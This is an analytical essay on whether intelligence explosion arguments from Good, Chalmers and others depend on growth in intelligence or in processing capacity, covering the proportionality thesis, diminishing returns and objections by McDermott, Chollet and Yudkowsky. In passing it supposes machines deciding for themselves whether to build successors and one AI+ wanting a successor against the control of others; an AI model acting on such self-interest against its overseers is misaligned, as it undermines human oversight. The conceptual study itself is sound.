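# Intelligence explosion arguments: do they need growth in intelligence or in processing capacity?

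## What is supposed to explode in an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level. It would start once machines became better than people at designing machines, because each generation would then design a more intelligent successor. The idea dates from the 1960s. For decades it appeared mostly in popular books and internet forums, and academic philosophers paid it little attention until David Chalmers analyzed it in depth in 2010.

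Philosophers and futurists are no longer the only people discussing an intelligence explosion. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for one. Their co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems might set it off. They note that, by Anthropic's own count, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% five months earlier.

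The term "intelligence explosion" implies that intelligence grows. Much of the writing about it concerns faster, more numerous or cheaper machines, and it is far from obvious that this is the same as growth in intelligence.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for the original argument. Spread over separate lines, it runs like this:

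1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines".
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. People who quote him often omit this condition.

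There is a gap between lines 3 and 4, because a single good design is not enough for an explosion. Chalmers (2010) fills it in *The Singularity* by arguing that a machine more intelligent than any human will be better than any human at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans could design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design a successor more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. If each machine designs such a successor, the result is a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines.

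That is a fair repair, but Chalmers writes "more intelligent" where Good wrote "better". A machine is better if it costs half as much to run, does the same work in half the time, or breaks down less often. An ultraintelligent machine could presumably design machines like these, which makes line 3 true. But none of them would be more intelligent than its designer, so line 4 is left without support.

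Good probably had better thinking in mind. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, but that people had more imagination. If speed were enough, the computers of 1965 would already have had an advantage over people. He also thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. But the three famous sentences leave open what kind of improvement he meant, and later writers have given different answers.

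### Four things that could grow

Picture an office with one clerk, who checks the company's books by adding up the columns.

A replacement who adds twice as fast has more *speed*. She finishes by lunch what took him all day, and she finds the same errors he would have found. For a machine, speed is the rate at which it carries out the steps of a given piece of thinking.

Hiring a second clerk just like the first raises the *number of copies*. The office can now check two ledgers a day, but a ledger that the clerks cannot split takes as long as before. Adding copies is easy with software, because anyone with the program and a spare computer can start another one.

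*Quality of thinking* is harder to define but fairly easy to recognise. It concerns which problems a mind can solve, and which methods occur to it, given the same time and help. Suppose the books add up, but a supplier has been billing for goods that never arrived. A cleverer clerk thinks of comparing the invoices with the warehouse's delivery notes and finds the fraud that afternoon. The original clerk would not have found it in a year of adding, and a roomful of clerks like him would only have confirmed that the columns were correct.

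*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much a system achieves per unit of computing. Suppose the clerk discovers that nobody reads half the entries he copies out, and he stops copying them. He writes no faster and is no shrewder, but the same check now takes half the pen strokes. Efficiency is hard to classify because the clerk can use the time he saves to go home early, take on a second ledger, or wonder about that supplier.

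AI developers face the same choice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, since more copies of a program can run on the same chips if each needs less computing. But developers also reduce the computing that training needs, and then the same chips can produce a more capable system. In the mathematical model that Chan and colleagues use, a single symbol, *A*, stands for "software quality" and covers both kinds of efficiency gain. They make the two cases behave alike by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in step with capability, which they say may be questionable.

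Speed and number of copies together make up *processing capacity*, or throughput, which is the number of computing operations that a system or a society of systems can carry out per second. Roughly the same capacity will run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind at a thousand times human speed. Better efficiency gets more out of the same capacity.

Even careful writers on the subject switch between these quantities. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is superhuman only in how fast it thinks. He kept "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed, and observed that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak version. Yet in the same essay, his own explanation of why progress would accelerate is about speed. He argues that people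 outpace natural selection because they can run what-ifs in their heads thousands of times faster than evolution can try things out, and that machines will run them faster still.

More recent authors tend to measure the amount of work AI does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the total "cognitive labour" that AI systems perform, and estimate that it is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace, as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which growth in any of the four quantities might in principle produce. Much of their case rests on the number of AI copies that could do research. A few thousand people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026),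 the philosopher Toby Ord remarks that a standard model of this kind describes a "labour explosion", a runaway growth in the amount of AI work done, and that an explosion of intelligence still needs to be modelled.

The forecasts could still be right. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to predict the pace of technology, and an enormous amount of ordinary research might well speed it up. But Good's conclusion was about intelligence, and reaching it from a large amount of ordinary thinking requires a further argument.

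### Each explosion without the other

Chalmers traces the idea of a *speed explosion* to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In a speed explosion, faster machines shorten the time needed to design still faster ones. Solomonoff also considered what Chalmers calls a *population explosion*, a rapid rise in the number of artificial researchers. Chalmers holds that the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion are "logically independent", meaning that either could in principle happen without the other.

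*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), computer scientist Marcus Hutter's reply to Chalmers, gives a good example of an explosion in speed alone. Software copies of human minds live in a simulated world and send out blueprints for faster computers. The simulation then runs on those computers, so the next blueprints arrive sooner. If the extra computing speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they can't tell that anything has changed, except that the outside world, if they can see it, appears to slow down. Processing speed has exploded, but the speed-up alone hasn't made any of them more intelligent.

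Intelligence could grow without any gain in speed in a line of machines that all think at the pace of a human brain. Suppose each machine spends two years designing a successor that is 10% more intelligent, assuming for now that such a percentage means something. After ten generations, or twenty years, the latest machine is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first. After 49 generations, or 98 years, it is more than 100 times as intelligent. Most people who use the word "explosion" would consider that slow, but it leaves human intelligence very far behind.

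Chalmers's own example combines the two. Each machine now takes two years of *its own* working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor arrives after two calendar years. Because it works twice as fast, it produces the next machine in one year, and that machine produces its successor in six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so an unlimited number of generations fits inside four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within that time. Mathematicians call such growth *singular*.

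At the tenth generation, about a day and a half of the four years remains, and the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first one but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The four-year deadline comes entirely from the doubling of speed, because without it the same ten generations would take two decades. Faster machines shorten the wait for each improvement in intelligence. Greater intelligence plausibly helps increase speed too, since more intelligent designers may find ways to build faster machines after human-level designers have run out of them, but the example just assumes that the doublings continue.

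The hundredfold gain in intelligence would require a machine more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first. Chalmers concedes that physics rules out an endless series of increases, but he argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both intelligence and speed could still far exceed the human level in a short time.

The independence claim establishes less than it seems to, because Chalmers builds part of it into his terms. He assumes that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. Someone who measures intelligence with a timed test will reject that assumption, since a faster candidate answers more questions in the time allowed. Hutter, who sympathises with Chalmers on nearly everything, finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, because some programs make better decisions when they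 have more computing power. The claim shows that one can change without the other, but not how often this happens in the machines people build.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The intelligence explosion is often called "the singularity", which adds another ambiguity. The term is older than the current debate. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

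Vinge gave the word its modern use. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, he calls an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* his first "fling" at the idea in print. In that piece, quoted in the science-fiction dictionary entry *Singularity*, he described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a transition beyond human understanding and compared it to the centre of a black hole. Chalmers credits the word's wider circulation to Vinge's 1993 essay and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's popular 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

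Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, even if no machine designs another. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite, as in the four-year example. Chalmers adopts the core sense, which is Good's process of machines designing more intelligent machines. This process need not include a speed explosion, and neither speed nor intelligence has to become infinite.

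People who use different senses of the term can easily talk past one another. A physicist who points out that nothing can compute infinitely fast has refuted the strict sense but not the core one. Evidence from a historian that inventions now spread faster than they once did supports only the loose sense. Chalmers was fond of the strict version. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to commentators, he recalls being fascinated by the idea that all of human history might converge on one point, and admits he was a little disappointed that later discussions had made it less prominent.

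### Why the answer matters

Which evidence is relevant depends on what people expect to grow. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and chip trends are the right evidence for a speed explosion. Chalmers gave hardware trends little weight because he thought the main obstacle was software: nobody had yet found the right algorithms. For an explosion in the quality of thinking, relevant evidence would include AI systems finding research methods that their predecessors missed and scoring higher on tests where extra time or extra copies would not have helped. Chips also matter to forecasts about the amount of research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that progress depends on very large experiments, in which case a shortage of computing power could hold up any number of automated researchers.

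## How does Chalmers's argument work?

Chalmers broke Good's reasoning into separate premises because he wanted anyone who denies that an intelligence explosion is coming to say exactly where the argument fails. The premises refer to three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

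The premises are:

1. *Equivalence*: before long, there will be AI.
2. *Extension*: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. *Amplification*: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise carries the rider "absent defeaters", and so does the conclusion, which is that superintelligence will arrive before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Other writers had made much bolder predictions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. Because his deadlines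 are so long, critics can't refute his argument by pointing out what current systems can't do, but the argument also supports no particular forecast for the next decade or two.

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a worldwide decision to stop the research. The definition has to be narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which is trivially true.

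Shortages are hard to classify. Suppose an AI+ knows how to design its successor but can't get the chips to train it. One could say that the machine has the ability but is in unfavourable circumstances, or that it never had the ability. Chalmers thinks the choice matters little, but it matters a lot for the question of whether an explosion needs processing capacity. If the shortage counts as a defeater, the argument can be sound even if no machine ever gets enough chips and no explosion happens. If it counts as a missing ability, the argument needs a supply of computing power as well as intelligence.

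### From people to AI+

Two arguments support the equivalence premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be an AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it much faster.

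Most classic objections to AI weaken Chalmers's argument less than one might expect. The philosopher John Searle held that a perfect emulation of a brain might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superhuman output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on physical processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes, because the argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. The remaining objection is that the brain isn't a machine, and that something nonphysical helps to drive it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this form but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

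Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom questioned the evolutionary argument in their commentary on Chalmers's 2010 paper. They worried that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was. Our own existence is therefore little evidence of how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating brain cells and their connections, another century for any internal structure that leaves out, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", which seems right.

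The extension premise depends on an *extendible method*, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If engineers reach human-level AI by such a method, they can improve the method a bit further and get AI+. Almost all of this is true by definition, and the only substantive claim is that the method will be extendible. Some methods aren't. Biological reproduction is the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observes that it can't be extended, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

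Brain emulation has the same defect, because a better emulation of an ordinary brain is just a more faithful copy of it. So the best argument for the equivalence premise describes a route to AI that doesn't obviously lead on to AI+. Chalmers replies that emulations would help in the search for an extendible method, because researchers could modify them, learn from them, and run them on faster hardware or in large clusters. This reply relies partly on speed and numbers. This gap in the argument matters less now than it did in 2010, since the leading companies build their systems by machine learning, which Chalmers listed as likely to be extendible.

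### The amplification step

The third premise is what makes this an argument about an explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ *AI₁*, its creator *AI₀*, and the difference in intelligence between them *δ*. Starting with AI₁, each machine creates the next, which exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ.

Suppose AI₀ scores 100 on some intelligence scale and AI₁ scores 110, so that δ is 10 points. The crucial assumption is that a designer who is δ more intelligent can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything the lesser designer could create. AI₀ created AI₁, which scores 110, so AI₁ can create a machine, AI₂, that scores at least 120. AI₂ is at least 10 points above AI₁, so by the same assumption it can create a machine that scores at least 130, and so on. This is a proof by mathematical induction, which establishes every step by showing that the first step holds and that each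 step implies the next.

Chalmers also considers treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. With a ratio of 1.1, reaching AI++ takes the 49 generations mentioned earlier. He admits that such an argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so it needs a measure reasonably close to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

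The argument's main substantive assumption is the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Apart from the point about measurement, the other steps are true by definition. AI₁ exists if any AI+ does, and a machine with the capacity to build a successor will build one, because anything that stopped it would count as a defeater.

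The thesis only needs to hold for one type of machine, for one value of δ, over a hundred generations or fewer. The series could start below the human level, with a fairly unintelligent program, provided the program could produce a significantly better version of itself and the new version could do the same. But Chalmers thought people were the clearest example of a system with that capacity, and said it wasn't obvious that anything less intelligent would have it.

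Because Chalmers stipulates that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, a copy of AI₁ that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast adds nothing to δ and so is not AI₂. He uses speed in an extra premise to support "soon after". He expects AI+ to run on hardware much faster than brains, so that each later step takes less time than the original step from people to AI+.

Superintelligence would therefore still come without fast hardware, though perhaps very late. But if the proportionality thesis is false, fast hardware might only produce the same mediocre designs sooner.

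### Diminishing returns

The thesis could fail in several ways. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level. Humans might fall just short of the intelligence needed to design a mind superior to their own. Or each gain might be smaller than the last, with a gain of 10% leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Chalmers regards this last possibility as perhaps the most serious. If the gains keep halving, even an endless series of them compounds to a total improvement of only about 21%, with 18 points coming from the first three generations. Someone 21% more intelligent than Einstein would be useful, but would not surpass Einstein by as much as Einstein surpassed a mouse.

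Halving is a severe case, though. Four patterns that all begin with a gain of 10% end up in very different places:

| Gain in each generation | Intelligence after 10 generations | After 49 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times the start | 107 times | no limit |
| 99% of the previous gain | 2.5 times | 42 times | about 17,000 times |
| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%…) | 1.33 times | 1.55 times | no limit |
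| half the previous gain (10%, 5%, 2.5%…) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

If each gain is 99% of the one before, returns diminish in every generation and the proportionality thesis is false, but intelligence still passes the hundredfold mark at the 65th generation. If the gain is 10% divided by the generation number, intelligence has no upper limit, but a hundredfold improvement would take some 60 billion billion generations. A critic who shows that returns diminish, or a defender who shows that intelligence has no ceiling, therefore still needs to know how quickly the gains shrink.

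Chalmers has a hunch that the increases won't shrink. He expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10%. His evidence is that fairly small differences in ability between people can make a huge difference to what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

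This is weak support for such an important claim. The example shows that a slightly better designer can produce something far more useful, but the thesis requires the product to be a better designer than its creator, and Turing's computers were not better designers than Turing. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the whole hypothesis rests on poorly supported growth assumptions, and this criticism seems right, at least for the 2010 paper.

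AI systems now help to build AI systems, which provides evidence that Chalmers didn't have. In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Two months later, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reported a more bullish estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, METR judged that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It attached substantial uncertainty to that figure, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Neither estimate is a direct test of the proportionality thesis, because both concern the pace of AI development,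 which extra work could raise as easily as better thinking.

### What else could stop it

Chalmers calls limits on intelligence, failure to take off and diminishing returns *structural obstacles*. The first two are less serious for his argument. Physics may limit intelligence, but it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of that limit. Failure to take off is less of a concern because people already write programs and simulate physical systems, which gives some reason to think they could emulate a brain and then improve on it.

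Chalmers also considers whether the process could get stuck. If designs are points on a landscape, with more intelligent designs on higher ground, a process that only takes small steps uphill will stop at the nearest hilltop, even if there's a mountain across the valley. Chalmers answers that a landscape with a huge number of dimensions has a huge number of ways up, and that designers can spot promising ground some distance away and leap to it. This seems a fair, if limited, answer, since engineers can leave a machine in pieces until the new design is ready, while evolution has to produce a working animal at every stage.

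Growth in one capacity might also fail to increase the capacities people care about, such as the capacity to do science. Chalmers treats this as a separate obstacle and suspects that enough of those capacities will grow with it.

*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters, cases in which the capacity exists but nobody uses it. Some depend on circumstances: Chalmers can't rule out a global war or a technological accident, possibly one caused by the machines themselves. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources, but he thinks the energy we can already expect to have would be enough for many generations of AI+, which could then find more.

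The others concern motivation, and Chalmers thinks these are the most likely to stop an explosion. People might no longer want to build AI+ as it gets closer, or governments might forbid it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't prevent it, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power built AI+ first. The machines might also be unwilling to build more intelligent successors, either because their designers made them so or because an AI+ was intelligent enough to see that such a successor was not in its interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted a successor might be enough for the explosion to proceed, but only if it was built before the others, which might otherwise be able to control it.

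These replies make the argument's conclusion rather conditional. The conclusion is about what people and machines will be able to do, and Chalmers thinks they may well decide not to do it.

### McDermott's objection and the superteacher

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper, and Chalmers answered them in 2012. One of the most hostile came from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who called the argument unsound on mathematical grounds. He wrote that a series of increases in intelligence, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

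Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions. Each machine in the series exceeds its creator by at least δ, and δ doesn't shrink, so McDermott was describing a different series. This is correct, but defining AI₂ as a machine that exceeds AI₁ by δ does not guarantee that AI₁ can build it. McDermott's point still raises a doubt about whether each next machine will exist, and therefore about the proportionality thesis. However, McDermott needed to show more than that a limit exists. Gains that shrink by 1% each time also get exponentially smaller, yet their limit is 17,000 times the starting point.

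McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without end. Chalmers pointed out that he had never said otherwise. His argument needs extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, a short distance, and after that he expects more intelligent machines to keep inventing new methods.

As a fallback, Chalmers argued that even if the best possible algorithms were only slightly better than human ones, speed and numbers could take machines most of the way to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so if there were 300 geniuses, the being would work nearly 50 billion times as fast as one of them. Chalmers thought the gap between such a being and a person would be at least as large as the gap between a person and a dog. This fallback relies on processing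 capacity and doesn't follow from his original argument, in which speed gains added nothing to intelligence.

Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it. This may be slightly unfair, because Awret (2012), the symposium's guest editor, reports in *Introduction* that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander did argue that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander instead addresses how far off human-level AI is and whether designers would first need to understand their own minds completely.

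A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley tested the thesis by applying Good's argument to education, where it works just as well. A superteacher is someone trained to be better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching. Since training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion".

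Teachers have been training teachers for thousands of years without an explosion in teaching ability. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing. Chalmers suggests two problems with the parody. It isn't clear that anyone knows how to train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, partly because the pupils' brains can only take in so much.

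Defenders of the intelligence explosion will say that AI designers have an advantage over teachers, because a designer can build a bigger brain, while a teacher has to work with the brains students already have. This is a good reply if the designer can get more hardware, but a designer with a fixed stock of chips is in much the same position as the teacher.

### Chollet's objection

Teachers also illustrate the more basic worry that a person's ability to design things may depend more on what other people have passed on than on the person's own brain. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made this worry the centre of his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

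Chollet holds that improving a brain isn't enough to increase intelligence, just as speeding up the conveyor belt isn't enough to increase a factory's output. A clever person born 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a few thousand words, had little chance to do anything clever. People with exceptionally high IQs today don't have exceptional power over the world. He argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI, but civilisation might, if many people worked on it for a long time using books, mathematics, computers and the internet. An AI with a better brain than ours would be one more contributor to civilisation, and could no more design its superior alone than we could. Chollet says the feedback loop has been running for centuries, and that science has progressed at a roughly linear rate throughout.

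This is an objection to the link in Chalmers's argument between intelligence and design capacity. If most of the capacity to design minds is in a mind's surroundings, a 10% better mind may be hardly any better at designing minds. Chalmers can accept part of this objection. He lists putting a brain in a more sophisticated environment as one way to make it more intelligent, and in 2012 he told critics who stressed the body and culture that AI designers could build those in.

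Yudkowsky is less accommodating and repeatedly asks why Chollet's reasoning doesn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest chimpanzee isn't remarkably powerful, but that doesn't imply that no primate will reach the Moon. All human brains have nearly the same design, so what a genius can achieve alone is weak evidence of what a very different kind of mind could do.

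Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Humans built up their mastery of Go over centuries of play and teaching, which makes it the kind of cultural achievement Chollet describes. AlphaGo Zero started with none of this knowledge and surpassed it after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters, so adding human brains together is evidently a poor way to make a better one.

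In MIRI's reply to the claim that science advances linearly, Yudkowsky agrees that recent progress looks linear, but blames bureaucracy and the fact that every newborn human has to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can be copied. He cites the exponential growth of the world economy as proof that bottlenecks don't always prevent such growth.

Yudkowsky's argument about what is possible is stronger than Chollet's. Chollet's premises don't establish that a machine could never outdo the civilisation that built it, and a Go program has already done so at Go. But Go was an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed, the program could easily play millions of games, and each game ended with a clear result. Someone designing a more intelligent AI has to train it to find out whether the idea works, which can be slow and expensive. Yudkowsky himself guesses that speeding up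 AI researchers a thousandfold might make progress only about fifty times faster.

Chollet's objection also exposes an ambiguity in Chalmers's series. AI₁ is more intelligent than any individual human, but no individual human will have created it. In one version of the proof, Chalmers says that AI₀ is "us". If that means the cleverest person alive, AI₁ is more intelligent by definition. If it means several thousand researchers with their computers and libraries, AI₁ could be more intelligent than each of them but a worse designer than the whole group, in which case there would be no reason to expect AI₂. The obvious remedy, running several thousand copies of AI₁, requires processing capacity.

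## Can the argument do without a notion of intelligence?

Every version of the argument so far ranks machines by intelligence, which only makes sense if intelligence is a single thing that comes in amounts. Many people doubt that it is. Psychologists who defend the idea usually mean *g*, or general intelligence, a statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in comments that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted on his blog, accepts *g* as a way of studying differences between people but calls it "completely irrelevant to AI".

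The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. To give every possible system one intelligence score, someone would have to list the kinds of mental task, weight each one, and add up the results. Someone else could choose different weights, rank the systems quite differently, and have an equally good claim to be measuring intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that if there is no single ranking, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

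Some of Chalmers's original commentators had similar doubts. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz complained that the argument proves "both too much and too little" and questioned whether general intelligence was a cogent concept. Chalmers's published reply responds to other parts of Prinz's commentary, but not to the doubt about intelligence. He had already offered an answer to that doubt in his 2010 paper, in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

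### G and H

Chalmers uses two capacities, *G* and *H*, to fill the two roles intelligence has in Good's argument. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in it brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have it. *H* is a capacity people care about. If we can create systems with more *G* than we have, and if enough extra *G* always brings some extra *H*, then both *G* and *H* will explode, absent defeaters.

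It makes sense to separate the capacity that drives the explosion from the capacities people care about, because most of the latter are not self-amplifying. Chalmers lists doing science, doing philosophy, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. A machine that is good at making peace has no obvious advantage in building better peacemakers. Its peacemaking ability would explode only if it increased along with some other capacity that explodes.

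His example of G is programming ability. It's reasonable to think that people can create better programmers than themselves, and that those programmers can create even better ones. For H he suggests some specific kind of reasoning, and scientific reasoning would qualify.

The formal version needs a few definitions. A *parameter* is a function that gives each cognitive system a positive number, such as a score for programming. For any parameter G, there is a second parameter, G′, which measures the capacity to *create* systems with G. If the best programmer that a system could create would score 120, then the system's G′ is 120. Chalmers then distinguishes two ways in which one parameter can track another:

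- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*, H(*a*)/H(*b*) is at least as large as G(*a*)/G(*b*). A system with twice the G has at least twice the H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H you care to name, there is a level of G high enough to guarantee it.

Either relation can hold for all systems or only for systems of a certain type. G is self-amplifying, relative to us, if we can create a system with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ "downstream" from us, which means in the line of successors with ever more G that begins with that system. The argument then has two premises:

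1. G is a self-amplifying parameter, relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks H, downstream from us.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be systems with far more G and far more H than any human.

Suppose human programmers score 100 and can create a machine that scores 120. That machine has 1.2 times our programming ability, so by strict tracking it has at least 1.2 times our capacity to create programmers. It can therefore create a machine that scores 144, which can create one that scores 173, and so on. By the 26th generation, programming ability is more than 100 times the human level.

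Scientific reasoning (H) doesn't have to improve as fast as programming ability (G). In one of Chalmers's examples, a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows by 20% per generation, that takes until the 38th generation, instead of the 26th if H kept pace with G. Loose tracking also allows much slower improvement. Suppose our scientific reasoning scores 10, and the score rises by one point each time programming ability doubles. Any level of scientific reasoning can then be reached, so loose tracking holds, but a hundredfold improvement takes 990 doublings, or about 3,764 generations. Loose tracking therefore implies very little about how much scientific reasoning will improve this century.

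Loose tracking can also fail altogether. Perhaps better code helps scientists analyse data and simulate experiments, but the remaining questions require ideas that programming skill can't supply. If the machines' scientific reasoning levels off at 50, it will never reach 51, however much their programming improves.

### What the substitution achieves

A 2012 blog post, *The Singularity Overview and Framework*, defends Chalmers's move on the grounds that whether there is "some truly general capacity called 'intelligence' matters not", so long as some self-amplifying capacity goes along with others of practical importance, such as doing science or working out how to reach a goal. This is right as a point about logic, because the argument is valid whatever G and H stand for. A critic who shows that intelligence is a collection of different abilities hasn't refuted it.

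But the argument still needs its hardest premise, that G strictly tracks G′. This is the proportionality thesis with a letter in place of the word "intelligence", so every worry about diminishing returns applies to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem also recurs on a smaller scale, because somebody has to decide whether a machine that writes fast code full of security holes is a better programmer than one that writes slow code that never fails. A narrow test would avoid the dispute, but the narrower the test, the less reason there is to expect a high scorer to be good at building the next machine.

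The defender also has too much freedom in choosing a scale, because a parameter only has to put systems in the right order to measure a capacity. If each generation of programming machines makes half as many mistakes as the last, the share of programs that fail might fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. We could score programming ability by the percentage of programs that work, which goes from 90 to 95 to 97.5 and never reaches 100, or by the number of programs written per failure, which goes from 10 to 20 to 40 and keeps doubling. Premise 1 is false on the first scale and true on the second, even though the machines are the same.

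Chalmers remarks in passing that one might also require the numbers to match the real degrees of the capacity. This requirement would settle the matter if anyone knew what the real degrees of programming ability were. Without the requirement, a defender who is confident that each machine can improve on itself can usually find a scale on which G explodes. The argument then depends mostly on premise 2, because a score that goes to infinity is only worth worrying about if something we care about increases with it.

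Daniel Dennett's *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) mostly treats Chalmers's paper as a kind of detective story, but Dennett has one concrete objection, which also concerns measurement. As Chalmers reports it, Dennett argued that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure will at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. This is a good answer for H, but it doesn't help with G, which has to be whatever actually makes a system better at building its successor. People may not have thought to value or measure that.

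### Can processing capacity be G?

Chalmers doesn't propose processing capacity as a candidate for G, but his definitions allow it. In some ways it is an ideal candidate. It can be measured in operations per second, an agreed unit, without deciding how to weight different parts of a score, and it is meaningful to say that one system has twice as much of it as another.

Let G be the number of operations a system carries out per second, and let G′ be the speed of the fastest machine it can create. G is self-amplifying only if a machine that is twice as fast can create something at least twice as fast as anything the slower machine could create.

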